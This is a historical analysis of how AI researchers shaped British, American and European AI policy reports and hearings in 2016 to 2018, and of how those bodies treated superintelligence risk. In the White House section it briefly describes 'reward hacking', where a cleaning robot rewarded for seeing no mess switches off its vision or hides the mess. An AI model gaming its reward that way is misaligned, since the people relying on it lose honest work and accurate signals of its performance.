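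According to Galanos's thesis, the drafters of this report consulted AI specialists only minimally, which seems harsh given that two specialists were among the first four witnesses. The influence of celebrities is plain in Blackwood's opening question but much harder to find in the recommendations. In 2014 Musk had called for national and perhaps international regulation, but the committee declined to propose any specific rules.

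### Who gave evidence to the Lords

In June 2017 the House of Lords asked its new committee to look at what progress in AI meant for the economy, ethics and society. The committee turned this into five questions, on everyday life, opportunities for the UK, risks, public engagement and ethics. Existential risk could fall under the question about risks, but neither the remit nor the questions specifically mentioned it. By then the government had its own interest in AI, having announced a review in March 2017 of how to grow the British AI industry.

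The committee received 223 written submissions and heard 57 oral witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. Going by the jobs in its list of witnesses, seven of the 57, or 12 per cent, were plainly AI researchers:

- Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford
- David Barber, who worked on machine learning at University College London
- Alan Winfield, professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England
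- Noel Sharkey, emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield
- Wolfgang Wahlster, head of the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence
- Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of BenevolentTech, part of the company BenevolentAI
- Hugh Harvey, a radiologist and clinical AI researcher at a London hospital trust

At least five others could arguably be counted. Wendy Hall and Peter McOwan were computer scientists with broader interests, Rosemary Luckin studied the design of technology for learners, Mark Briers ran a defence programme at the Alan Turing Institute, and Kriti Sharma was in charge of AI at the software company Sage. Including all five would bring the total to 12, or 21 per cent, and adding the technical managers from IBM and the chip company Nvidia would bring it to about a quarter. Bostrom, who appeared in the first session, does not count under the rule used here.

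The remaining witnesses included lawyers, regulators, campaigners, business executives, investors, three journalists and two ministers. The 12 per cent share partly reflects the committee's agenda, since many sessions covered matters such as hospital data, schools, employment and legal liability, where a machine-learning researcher has no special expertise. The first session is a fairer test. Its three witnesses were Bostrom, the philosopher best known for warning about superintelligence, and two computer scientists, Hall and Wooldridge, one of whom was certainly an AI researcher.

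The committee also heard from researchers outside the formal sessions. Eight of its members visited DeepMind in September 2017 and met two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In November six members went to Cambridge, where Christopher Bishop, who ran Microsoft's laboratory there, told them that AI was overhyped but that software development was going through a transformation. The company ASI Data Science taught the committee how to programme a neural network. The committee also received written evidence from DeepMind, Google, Britain's society for AI research, the AI researcher Toby Walsh and seven academics writing jointly, including Alan Bundy, a veteran of the field. The Future of Humanity Institute, CSER and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence sent evidence too.

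None of the 13 members declared any work in AI research. The chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, was a partner in a law firm. The others included the sociologist Anthony Giddens, the film producer David Puttnam, the science writer Matt Ridley and the Bishop of Oxford. The staff were a clerk, a policy analyst and an assistant. But the committee had a specialist adviser throughout, Mateja Jamnik, who was Reader in Artificial Intelligence at Cambridge and went with the members on their visits to DeepMind and Cambridge. An adviser does not decide what a report recommends, but she can tell the members when they have misunderstood something. In this respect the Lords were better placed than a committee that met researchers only as witnesses.

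### The verdict on superintelligence

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence judged in the summary of its report that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". Its members had discussed machines far cleverer than people and a world without work, but believed that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The report's chapter on reducing risks covers legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons.

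The committee gave little evidence for setting superintelligence aside, and most of it came from AI researchers. At the start of the report, the committee said it would be discussing narrow AI, meaning systems that perform specific tasks, unless it stated otherwise. It chose this focus because all the recent progress had been in narrow systems, which would probably affect people most, and because there had been "little to no progress" towards artificial general intelligence. It cited Wooldridge's written evidence for the second point.

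In a chapter on public attitudes, the committee added that many AI researchers, and others connected with AI development, blamed Hollywood and inaccurate reporting for giving the public too negative a view of AI. Some of them said that talk of superintelligence distracted from more immediate problems, and for this the committee cited Walsh and John Naughton, a professor who also wrote about technology for newspapers.

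Wooldridge and Walsh were well qualified to say what AI could do in 2017, and the statement about general AI was defensible as a description of that year. It is weaker as a reason for ranking the risks, because a technology can make little progress for years and then a great deal. Huw Price's point about improbable disasters also applies, since a remote chance of extinction might deserve more attention than a likely nuisance. The complaint about distraction instead concerns how the public and politicians divide their attention, so it could be correct even if the danger were real.

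The researchers also had a stake in how the public saw AI. According to the committee, the witnesses who wanted a more positive account of AI feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops in the 1990s and 2000s, and some thought it could make their work more difficult. But the committee also reported the view of David Spiegelhalter, president of the Royal Statistical Society, that researchers were themselves responsible for clarity and should be working with the media. It included a complaint that scientists exaggerated what AI could do to win grants. It concluded that the government should not try to promote an entirely positive view of AI and should also explain the risks.

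The verdict is hard to reconcile with the committee's visit to DeepMind. The committee's note of the meeting lists among the company's objectives the world's first general-purpose learning machine, able to adapt to any task. It also records that AI was in its infancy and that no one could fully comprehend what future systems might do. DeepMind's founders were at least as well qualified as Wooldridge to judge the prospects, and they were spending a great deal of money on the assumption that general AI was achievable. That doesn't prove they were right, but the committee had heard AI researchers on both sides of the question and based its definition on the more cautious view.

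Winfield argued the most directly for treating AI as ordinary engineering. In the 17 October session of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Corrected oral evidence* (2017), he described AI systems as engineered products "like washing machines and word processors". Where lives depend on them, he said, they should meet the same standards of provable safety as an aircraft's autopilot. But unlike a washing machine, a chatbot or a care robot can lead people to believe that it cares about them, and he thought this potential for deception needed special ethical attention. Clement-Jones remarked that Winfield was "stripping away the mystique".

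Konstantinos Karachalios, who ran the standards body of the engineers' association IEEE and had a doctorate in nuclear reactor safety, sat beside Winfield. He told the committee about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 saw computers report an American attack and decided to ignore them. Karachalios said there would not be much future for people if they ever lost the ability to overrule their machines in that way. Such a disaster would not require superintelligence, only a computer that was wrong and an officer who believed it. The example shows that the line between mundane risks and the end of humanity was less clear than the committee's summary made it seem.

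### Where researchers influenced the text

An AI researcher's influence on the report is clearest in its pages on autonomous weapons. Britain's Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Sharkey told the committee that this definition set the bar so high that it was meaningless, and that it was out of step with the rest of the world. He supplied definitions from other countries, most of them members of NATO, which depended only on how far a human was involved in choosing and attacking targets. The committee printed them, agreed that the British definition was "clearly out of step", and warned that it weakened Britain's part in international talks. It recommended that the government convene a panel of military and AI experts to agree a new definition within eight months.

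Sharkey also questioned what arms companies said about their products. Alvin Wilby, a vice-president of the defence company Thales, had cited the Israeli Harpy drone as an autonomous weapon already in use, because it can circle over an area and decide which target to attack. Sharkey answered that the Harpy was a fairly simple computational system. He said manufacturers exaggerated the sophistication of their weapons in marketing and played it down when the United Nations looked into them. Two of the reasons for bringing AI researchers into policy apply here. Sharkey corrected an official definition and gave the committee grounds to doubt an industry's claims, and he was free to do so because he did not work for that industry. He was not neutral, since he had long campaigned against such weapons, but anyone could check the definitions he supplied.

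Winfield may also have had an effect. He told the committee that it should always be possible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. He admitted that this would rule out deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress, and that many of his colleagues would be "very cross". The committee did not go that far, but it wrote that companies must make their systems more intelligible, and that otherwise regulators might have to prohibit opaque ones in significant and sensitive areas of life. Other witnesses had also asked for more transparency, so this can't be credited to Winfield alone.

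The institutes that worked on existential risk influenced what the committee said about crime, not about runaway machines. The committee drew on the Future of Humanity Institute's evidence to explain how AI could automate "spear phishing", in which a fraudster writes a deceptive email to suit a particular victim. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre told visiting members that their colleagues in AI were often naive about how others might use their work. They suggested that about 1 per cent of AI research on applications with a high risk of misuse should stay unpublished. When the committee put this to Briers and to Chris Hankin, who ran a security institute at Imperial College, both preferred guidelines to fixed rules. In the end the committee recommended that universities and research councils refuse money to AI researchers who had not shown how others might misuse their work and how they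 would prevent it.

The researchers mostly argued for restraint in regulating AI. Wooldridge told the committee that "AI-specific legislation is not the right way to go". Bundy and his colleagues thought existing laws already covered most products that contained AI, and DeepMind worried that governments would regulate too early. Many others, including a professor of law, the Law Society and the trade body techUK, argued along similar lines. The committee concluded that blanket regulation of AI would be inappropriate at that stage and that each sector's existing regulator should deal with AI.

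### The AI Council and the global summit

The idea for the AI Council originally came not from the committee but from a review of the AI industry that the government had announced in March 2017. Wendy Hall and Pesenti chaired the review, and civil servants staffed it. Their October 2017 report made 18 recommendations on skills, data, research and the adoption of AI by business, including a council in which industry and experts would help to coordinate and grow AI in the UK. The government accepted the idea the next month and described the council as "industry-led". Pesenti told the Lords that he wanted a mixture of industry, universities and government, with one or two representatives each from large companies and start-ups.

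The committee wanted this council to help design a voluntary scheme by which companies would tell consumers when AI was making significant or sensitive decisions about them. It also wanted the council to oversee a national policy framework, which a new Government Office for AI would write, and to contribute to an ethical code for organisations that used AI. None of these tasks concerned existential risk. An industry-led body would also have been an odd choice for examining that risk, since its members would have been judging the dangers of their own products.

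The committee itself recommended the global summit, asking the government to convene it in London by the end of 2019. Governments, companies, academics and civil society would take part on as equal a footing as possible, to agree on a common framework for the ethical development and use of AI. The committee thought Britain could not match American and Chinese investment but might lead on ethics.

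In 2017 the British government asked a computer scientist and the head of an AI company to lead an official review of AI policy, known as the Hall–Pesenti review. People with technical knowledge were therefore doing more than answering politicians' questions. But the review addressed only the question the government had set, which was how to make Britain a good place for AI businesses.

### What remains of the absence claim

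In the Lords session of October 2017, Ridley told a story about Ian Wilmut, the scientist who had cloned Dolly the sheep. The organisers of a similar hearing had asked Wilmut to explain the science and then leave the room while "the grander people" discussed the ethics, which made him very cross. The two parliamentary inquiries treated AI researchers better, asking them about ethics, regulation and the distant future as well as how the technology worked. The Lords also had an AI researcher as an adviser.

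The claim of "overall absence" is therefore wrong about the evidence given to both inquiries. It is more accurate about who set the agenda in 2016, when Blackwood started from Musk, and about who wrote the reports, because politicians and their staff had the final say over both. Even on these points it needs qualifying, because by 2017 the Lords were working from a remit with no obvious link to Musk or Hawking, and Jamnik was advising the people who wrote their report.

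Galanos worried that commentators without knowledge of AI were leading governments to take a far-fetched danger too seriously. In Parliament, most of the AI researchers who addressed the danger played it down, and the Lords accepted their judgment. If those researchers had drafted the report, it would probably have included even less about existential risk. It would have been more accurate only if they were right about the future, which their knowledge of current systems did not guarantee.

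An appendix to the Lords report contains an argument for listening to outside experts. It is a history of British AI policy that the committee commissioned from Angélica Agredo Montealegre, a doctoral student at King's College London. She discussed a review of the field that the applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote for a public research funder in 1973. Lighthill doubted that anyone would build a general-purpose AI in the twentieth century, if ever. Some AI researchers objected that he was not a specialist, and leading figures in the British field were more hopeful than he was. Lighthill was what Galanos calls an expanding expert, and he was right about the twentieth century. Agredo Montealegre concluded that advice from experts outside the field had been useful and could have improved policy if governments had heeded it. But unlike Musk, who was answering a question from an audience,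 Lighthill had been commissioned to study the field, and he wrote a report that its leading figures answered point by point.

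## The White House report and Congress, 2016 to 2018

The White House released a report on AI on 12 October 2016, the same day as the Commons committee. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the American government, produced the report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It is one of the three documents that Galanos compared. The report openly discusses superintelligence and says that in a dystopian version of an intelligence explosion, humans could end up "extinct at worst".

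### How officials prepared the report

The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the President, began work on the report in May 2016, announcing a working group and a series of public workshops. Musk may have contributed to the report's attention to superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes a *Wired* interview in which President Barack Obama said "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk". Obama was explaining why it would be prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching, though he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. The report's drafters wrote that "some influential industry leaders" had highlighted fears about superintelligence.

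AI researchers supplied much of the evidence. More than 2,000 people attended the five workshops, and the AAAI co-hosted one. *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016) describes the first two. Oren Etzioni opened the series in Seattle by arguing that there was ample time to deal with AGI later and that jobs and privacy should come first. Dietterich and Horvitz spoke at the second, in Washington. A later workshop in Pittsburgh dealt with safety and control. Its speakers included Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

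The office also received 161 written responses to a request for information. MIRI published extracts from those that dealt with safety or the long term. The extracts are therefore not a representative sample, but they include statements from the field's main professional bodies. The AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom's book and prominent people from "non-AI disciplines" had presented it. Sven Koenig, writing for the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, complained that the media featured "the opinions of celebrity non-experts". Galanos made the same complaint in print two years later.

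Government staff wrote the White House report. The co-chairs of the subcommittee behind it were Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist then serving as deputy chief technology officer, and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Felten was known for his work in computer security, so he does not count as an AI researcher under the rule used here, but he could question one as a fellow computer scientist.

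In one place the drafters used AI researchers' own words, reprinting a list of five problems from a paper Amodei had written with colleagues at Google and elsewhere. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot as its example. One problem is "reward hacking", in which a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its vision or hide the mess under something it cannot see through. Another is that the robot may need to ask people whether an object is rubbish, but cannot ask about every sweet wrapper. Bostrom's institute recommended research on both problems in its own response, so Bostrom, a philosopher worried about extinction, and these researchers were asking the government to fund some of the same work.

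Galanos's judgment that the drafters consulted AI specialists only minimally does not fit this record. Bundy (2017), in *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”*, thought they had consulted widely. He also praised them for "wisely" ignoring the idea that machines might supplant humanity, but they had considered it and given a reason for setting it aside.

### The reason for setting superintelligence aside

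The National Science and Technology Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to address the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, and to fund research on more advanced systems and how to manage them.

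This is a better argument than saying that superintelligence is far off. If one course of action is best whether or not a danger is real, a government can choose it without knowing how likely the danger is, so Huw Price's point about improbable disasters does not refute the argument.

The claim is weak because it says the two sets of policies are only "almost" the same. Price sent the White House a response that cited an estimate by I. J. Good. Good reckoned that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the British economy and supposed that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do that much harm instead. With so much at stake, a small difference between the two sets of policies could matter more than everything they share. The drafters did not consider what such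 differences might be. A government that believed the fears might, for instance, have spent far more on safety research or started talks with other countries about limits.

In 2016, though, even the people most worried about superintelligence asked for little else. MIRI had advised the White House "against broad regulatory interventions", and it called the report's advice on AGI reasonable. The Future of Life Institute asked for more research money. Officials found a general consensus among respondents that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time.

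The drafters had much weaker grounds for their statement about timing. They attributed to "the private-sector expert community" a consensus that general AI was at least decades away, and agreed with it. They cited no survey for this, and their own footnote gave a range of expert opinion that began in 2030, 14 years later. Later in the report, they cited a survey, co-written by Bostrom, in which half the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. Yet in the covering letter the President's science adviser and chief technology officer called it "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. Researchers who gave it at least even odds by 2040 would hardly have called it very unlikely by 2036. Halfway through those 20 years, the officials' forecast already looks overconfident.

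They did make some provision for being wrong. They recommended that the government watch for milestones on the way to general AI, and that companies warn it when one was near. Researchers at the workshops and related meetings had suggested three kinds of milestone:

- a single system that can handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as all the routine cleaning of a house
- a single method that does work which previously needed several
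- a solution to a particular technical problem, above all "transfer learning", in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another

### The Senate hearing of November 2016

Seven weeks later a Senate subcommittee held what its chairman, the Republican Ted Cruz, called the first congressional hearing on AI. Cruz invited five witnesses, according to his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. Four appeared: Horvitz, Moore, Greg Brockman of the research company OpenAI, and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. All four count as AI researchers, though Moore and Brockman also ran organisations. The fifth, a professor of genomic medicine, was not among the witnesses listed in the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016).

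Cruz's opening statement was about economic growth, jobs, privacy and the danger of losing ground to China and Russia. Later he brought up Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and asked whether Musk was right to worry about "summoning the demon". The witnesses saw no imminent threat. Moore called existing systems "idiot savants", which can search only the space people prescribe for them. Brockman thought general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016), and preferred to work on questions people could already answer.

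But the witnesses also agreed that it was time to start thinking about the dangers. Horvitz, who had commissioned the AAAI's sceptical panel in 2008, said it was useful to imagine what could go wrong in order to prevent it. Brockman's written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, compared AI with the internet, whose designers had added security as an afterthought, and said that companies such as Target were still suffering from the mistake. He asked the government to measure progress in AI regularly and to coordinate with industry on safety. The most common recommendation to senators was to spend more on basic research, which may have been good advice but came from people who worked in the field that would receive the money.

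### Musk's appeal to the governors

In July 2017 Musk spoke to the National Governors Association. He called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and asked for regulation in advance. Governments usually regulate an industry only after something has gone badly wrong, and he thought that would be too late for AI. As a first step, he wanted a public body to learn what was happening in the field.

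AI researchers who replied in public were mostly unconvinced. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, asked what existing behaviour Musk wanted regulation to change. He pointed out that Hawking and others who called AI an existential threat did not work in AI. In September Etzioni argued in *The New York Times* for regulating particular uses of AI, such as driverless cars, instead of the whole field. One of the rules he proposed would require an AI system to disclose that it is not human.

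Brooks's question was a good one, because in 2017 nobody could point to a system that threatened civilisation, and a law has to apply to something. But it was a weak objection to Musk's first step, which closely resembled earlier recommendations by Obama and Brockman that the government track how fast AI was improving. Brooks's remark about who was giving the warnings also did not apply to Russell.

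### The House hearing of June 2018

Barbara Comstock, a Republican who chaired a joint hearing of two House subcommittees on 26 June 2018, quoted Musk's phrase about civilisation in her opening statement. She asked whether people might one day lose control of their machines, according to the transcript, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). She called the idea "farfetched", though scientists were discussing it, and said her constituents were more concerned about jobs, privacy and cybersecurity.

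Three witnesses testified, two of them AI researchers. Brockman returned for OpenAI, and Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory and was chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, represented AI4ALL, a charity that teaches AI to high-school students from underrepresented groups. The third, Tim Persons, was chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency. Jaime Carbonell, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon, sent written testimony but missed the hearing because of a medical emergency.

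Brockman had become less willing to put artificial general intelligence (AGI) far in the future. He told the members that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. This amounted to a 300,000-fold increase, while the usual improvement in computer chips would have given a 12-fold increase over the same period. He expected the trend to continue for another five years. He did not know whether this would be enough to produce AGI, but said "we can't confidently rule it out". He also said that a single technique, the artificial neural network, now lay behind all of modern AI, from speech recognition to computer vision. This sounds much like the second milestone that researchers had described to the White House two years earlier.

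Persons told the members that general AI was unlikely to arrive "for decades if at all". Daniel Lipinski, a Democrat, noticed that this differed from Brockman's testimony and asked both men to explain. Persons replied that many people in the field were mildly sceptical, because human intelligence is hard to imitate and nobody has properly defined it. He was reporting what a group of experts had told the GAO, and another member, Bill Foster, pointed out that their opinions were already a year old. Brockman was describing measurements that his own company, OpenAI, had just published. On this question, a researcher gave Congress recent first-hand evidence that a capable official could not, although OpenAI also had an interest in persuading people that AGI might be near.

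Of the 12 members who asked questions, only Marc Veasey, a Democrat from Texas, asked directly whether the worst-case scenarios deserved concern. Brockman said there were real risks from malicious users, from systems built unsafely, and from the values and ownership of the technology. Persons warned against letting science fiction drive the discussion. Li did not reply to Veasey, but later told another member that her "doomsday scenario" was waking up in 20 years to find that the people developing AI still lacked diversity.

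Foster, a physicist who had used neural networks in the 1990s, asked whether anyone on the panel thought Congress had enough technical capacity to deal with such issues, and nobody said yes. He wanted Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which it had stopped funding in the 1990s.

### Whom the witnesses worked for

AI researchers made six of the seven appearances at these two hearings, a far larger share than before the Lords committee. That share may not be typical, because Congress held other hearings on AI in these years, including a Senate hearing on machine learning in December 2017.

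| Hearing | Witness | Position at the time | AI researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, November 2016 | Eric Horvitz | Director of a Microsoft research laboratory | Yes |
| | Andrew Moore | Dean at Carnegie Mellon, formerly a vice-president of Google | Yes |
| | Greg Brockman | Chief technology officer of OpenAI | Yes |
| | Steve Chien | Senior research scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Yes |
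| House, June 2018 | Tim Persons | Chief scientist of the GAO | No |
| | Greg Brockman | Chief technology officer of OpenAI | Yes |
| | Fei-Fei Li | Professor at Stanford and chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud | Yes |

Only Horvitz worked mainly for a large technology company, but some of the others also had ties to industry. Li had a post at Google, and Moore had previously worked there. Brockman told the senators that, according to Moore, 10 to 20 per cent of the staff he hired would commonly take leave to work in industry or start a company. Two technology executives, Sam Altman and Musk, chaired OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. Musk's warnings therefore reached Congress both through politicians who quoted him and, less directly, through an AI researcher from OpenAI.

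Commercial interest does not explain the doubts about existential risk very well. At the House hearing, Brockman, who worked for a company trying to build AGI, took the possibility most seriously, and Persons, a civil servant with no product to sell, took it least seriously. Commercial interest may better explain the witnesses' views on regulation. When asked whether the government needed a new agency for AI, Brockman said that existing agencies were well suited to the work, while Persons called for new regulatory approaches, including "sandboxes" in which companies could test products under a regulator's supervision.

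Researchers in Washington mostly asked the government to pay for research, measure progress, and leave general regulation of AI for later. They did not advise it to ignore the long term altogether. Their advice depended on officials who could follow the measurements and recognise in time that circumstances had changed. The White House drafters saw this need and recommended that agencies recruit technical experts at a senior level and give them enough "seats at the table" when setting rules for products that use AI. Galanos made a similar recommendation in 2018, although the White House report was one of the documents that Galanos criticised.

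## The European Parliament's robotics resolution of 2017

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robots and AI by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster, refers to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and raises the idea that some robots might one day become "electronic persons". If a lack of expertise makes official documents worse, the effect should be visible in this resolution.

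The resolution was a request to the European Commission, not a law. The Commission, the European Union's executive, proposes legislation, and the Parliament can only ask it to do so. A resolution of this kind opens with recitals, which are clauses beginning "whereas" that give the reasons, followed by numbered requests.

### Who prepared the resolution

The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics and AI on 20 January 2015. Hawking's warning to the BBC seven weeks earlier and the open letter on AI research nine days earlier may have played a part, but the committee had also heard from Andrea Bertolini, a legal scholar in Pisa, in September 2014. The Europe Regulates Robotics Summer School's *Dr. Bertolini will present his research on the Regulation of Robotics* (2016) credits that appearance with starting the debate that led to the working group. Bertolini was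 the school's scientific coordinator, so the account is not neutral, but it fits the group's purpose. According to the European Parliament's *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, the committee wanted to prepare civil law rules, which cover matters such as who pays when a machine injures someone.

The working group consisted of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) from four committees. Its chair, the Luxembourg social democrat Mady Delvaux, also wrote the draft resolution. In the explanatory statement to the draft, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Delvaux (2016) mentioned consulting experts "from very diverse backgrounds" but did not name them.

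Some of the names are known from a public hearing on 21 April 2016. EU Reporter's *Rise of the robots* quotes four of the experts:

- Bertolini, who asked for a European agency to develop technical standards for robots
- Pawel Kwiatkowski of a Warsaw law firm, who wondered whether a robot could express an intention in the legal sense
- Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician from Gothenburg who had written about existential risk
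- Niel Bowerman, assistant director of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)

None of the four counts as an AI researcher under the rule used here. Häggström warned that new developments "might happen sooner than we think". According to FHI, Bowerman told the committee that some advances in AI could be destabilising and that some nations might adapt badly. Delvaux finished the draft less than six weeks later.

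AI researchers appear by name only after that. The European Parliament's *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the draft programme for a workshop on 17 October 2016, lists Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padua and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. It describes both as signatories of the January 2015 open letter, so the organisers may have used the letter to find them. They were to speak in a session on whether AI would bring "utopia or destruction", after a keynote on AI as a threat that did not yet have a confirmed speaker. The committee's list of proposed amendments is dated nine days after the workshop, which left little time for the researchers' advice to affect it. They could still have influenced the final negotiations, since the committee did not vote until January 2017.

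### The survival of the species

Delvaux's draft plainly stated an existential risk. It said that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and that, if people had not prepared, this could challenge their ability to control their own creation, and so perhaps also their ability "to ensure the survival of the species". The European Parliament's adopted version, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), keeps only the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity".

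The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), the committee's list, shows how MEPs wanted to change this recital. Three liberal members, Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, proposed deleting it. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wanted to keep the claim about intelligence and drop everything about control and survival. Delvaux proposed replacing "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective", but kept the reference to the survival of the species. The adopted sentence combines Voss's cut with Delvaux's change of timescale. The members attached no reasons to these amendments.

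Neither the draft nor the adopted resolution mentions Hawking, Musk or Gates. One MEP, Notis Marias, proposed a recital stating that "internationally acknowledged scholars such as Steven Hawking" had objected to the technology, but it was not adopted.

Gates, Hawking and Musk do all appear in a study that the committee commissioned from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France. This is the European document that Galanos compared with the Commons and White House reports. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) wrote that the three men had revived old fears of artificial creatures, "and not without justification". Her only source for their warnings was a newspaper article. She also cited the computer scientist Bill Joy's prediction that intelligent robots could lead to human extinction, but dated it to 2007, the year of a reprint. Joy had first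 published it in *Wired* in 2000.

Nevejans then argued that if robots became conscious, they would by extension become faster, more intelligent and almost immortal, and that natural selection might then wipe humanity out. She recommended strict control of any research that could make a robot conscious. Her argument is close to a misreading that Muehlhauser had corrected in 2014, since Bostrom's argument does not require a conscious machine. An AI researcher or a philosopher who knew the debate would probably have caught the mistake.

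Galanos's claim that celebrities influenced policy documents therefore fits the study much better than the resolution. Nevejans completed the study in October 2016, too late to have inspired Delvaux's sentence about survival, and the Parliament removed that sentence after receiving the study. Häggström and Bowerman are more likely sources for the sentence because they spoke to the committee shortly before Delvaux finished the draft, but this is a guess based on the dates. Another recital refers to sharing the benefits of AI while "avoiding potential pitfalls", a phrase that also occurs in the open letter of 2015, but the phrase is so common that this is weak evidence of borrowing.

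Removing the sentence may not have improved the resolution. "A few decades" fairly summarized the expert surveys that Owen Cotton-Barratt had described to British MPs a week before the date on Delvaux's draft, and "in the long-term" is vaguer. Delvaux had also hedged the claim about survival with "could" and "perhaps". Many AI researchers would have disagreed with the claim, but Russell and some others would not have.

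The Parliament remained concerned about control and added a demand that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". The draft contained a request to the Commission for research that included a way of checking results in the short term. In the final version, the request is for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities". The resolution was close to the 2015 letter, whose signatories had asked for research without mentioning extinction.

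### Frankenstein and Asimov

The opening recital claims that people have always fantasised about building intelligent machines, citing Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robots of Karel Čapek, "who coined the word". The last detail is a small mistake, since Čapek credited his brother Josef with the word "robot". Schaake and two colleagues wanted to delete the recital, as did Eleftherios Synadinos, a Greek member. The recital makes no technical claim and has no legal effect, but it was a poor introduction to rules on insurance and made the resolution easy to mock.

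The recital on Asimov is worse because it tries to give his laws a practical role. Asimov's robots may not harm people, must obey them, and must protect themselves unless this conflicts with the other two duties. He later added a law against harming humanity. Delvaux wrote that, until robots became self-aware, the laws had to apply to the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody could convert the laws into machine code.

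Delvaux was right that Asimov's laws could not be converted into code. Engineers can program a robot arm to stop when it meets resistance, but nobody knew how to specify "harm" so that a machine would recognise it in every situation. Bostrom and Russell had described the same difficulty with human values. But it does not follow that the laws apply to engineers instead. Nevejans pointed out that Asimov wrote them for robots and left them deliberately vague because this made for better plots. A rule that a robot must protect its own existence is also of little use to a manufacturer.

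The Parliament dropped the reference to self-awareness but kept Asimov's laws, adding that they applied to the makers of robots with "built-in autonomy and self-learning". That phrase came from an amendment by Therese Comodini Cachia and Michał Boni, who had wanted to apply the laws to the processes that give robots these abilities. This would have been even harder to put into practice.

### Computations that people can understand

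The resolution's most serious technical problem is the requirement in paragraph 12 that it "must always be possible" to reduce an AI system's computations to a form people can understand. The paragraph begins with a reasonable request that people should always be able to obtain the reasons for an AI-assisted decision that substantially affects someone's life. Delvaux's draft had no such paragraph, though its annex included a request that designers make it possible to reconstruct and trace a robot's decisions.

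A neural network that recognises faces may perform millions of multiplications, using numbers learned in training. An engineer can list them all, but a reader would learn almost nothing from the list. The engineer can instead briefly explain which features of the image mattered most, but this omits most of the computation and may be misleading. In 2017 nobody knew how to produce a complete and easily understood account of a large network. If regulators had applied the paragraph literally, they would have had to ban most of the systems behind the recent progress in AI.

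A legislature may still accept that consequence, and Alan Winfield knowingly proposed something similar to the House of Lords later that year. But the Parliament gave no sign of knowing about it. An AI researcher involved in the drafting could have explained it in a few minutes and left the decision to the politicians.

The same paragraph proposes that advanced robots carry a "black box" to record their operations, "including the logic that contributed to its decisions". Recording what a robot's sensors detected and what commands it carried out is ordinary engineering, much like an aircraft's flight recorder, and would help investigators after an accident. Recording the logic in a useful form is much harder, for the reason just given.

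### The register and electronic persons

The Parliament also wanted a European register of advanced robots. This was technically feasible, since countries already register cars and aircraft, but the Commission would first have had to decide what to register. The resolution defines a smart robot as one that has sensors or exchanges data, has at least a minor physical form, adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, and is not alive. It does not have to be able to learn. This definition includes robot vacuum cleaners but excludes programs without a body, however capable, and therefore much of what people fear when they talk about AI surpassing human intelligence.

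Nevejans also noticed that surgeons operate most surgical robots by remote control and pilots control most drones, so neither machine really fits the definition, although the draft discussed both. She disliked the word "smart" because she thought the public would imagine an almost human machine, while an international standard applies the word even to a factory robot that uses a camera to pick up parts. The adopted version limits the register to specific categories of robots "where relevant and necessary", which is more practical but postpones the difficult choice of which categories to include.

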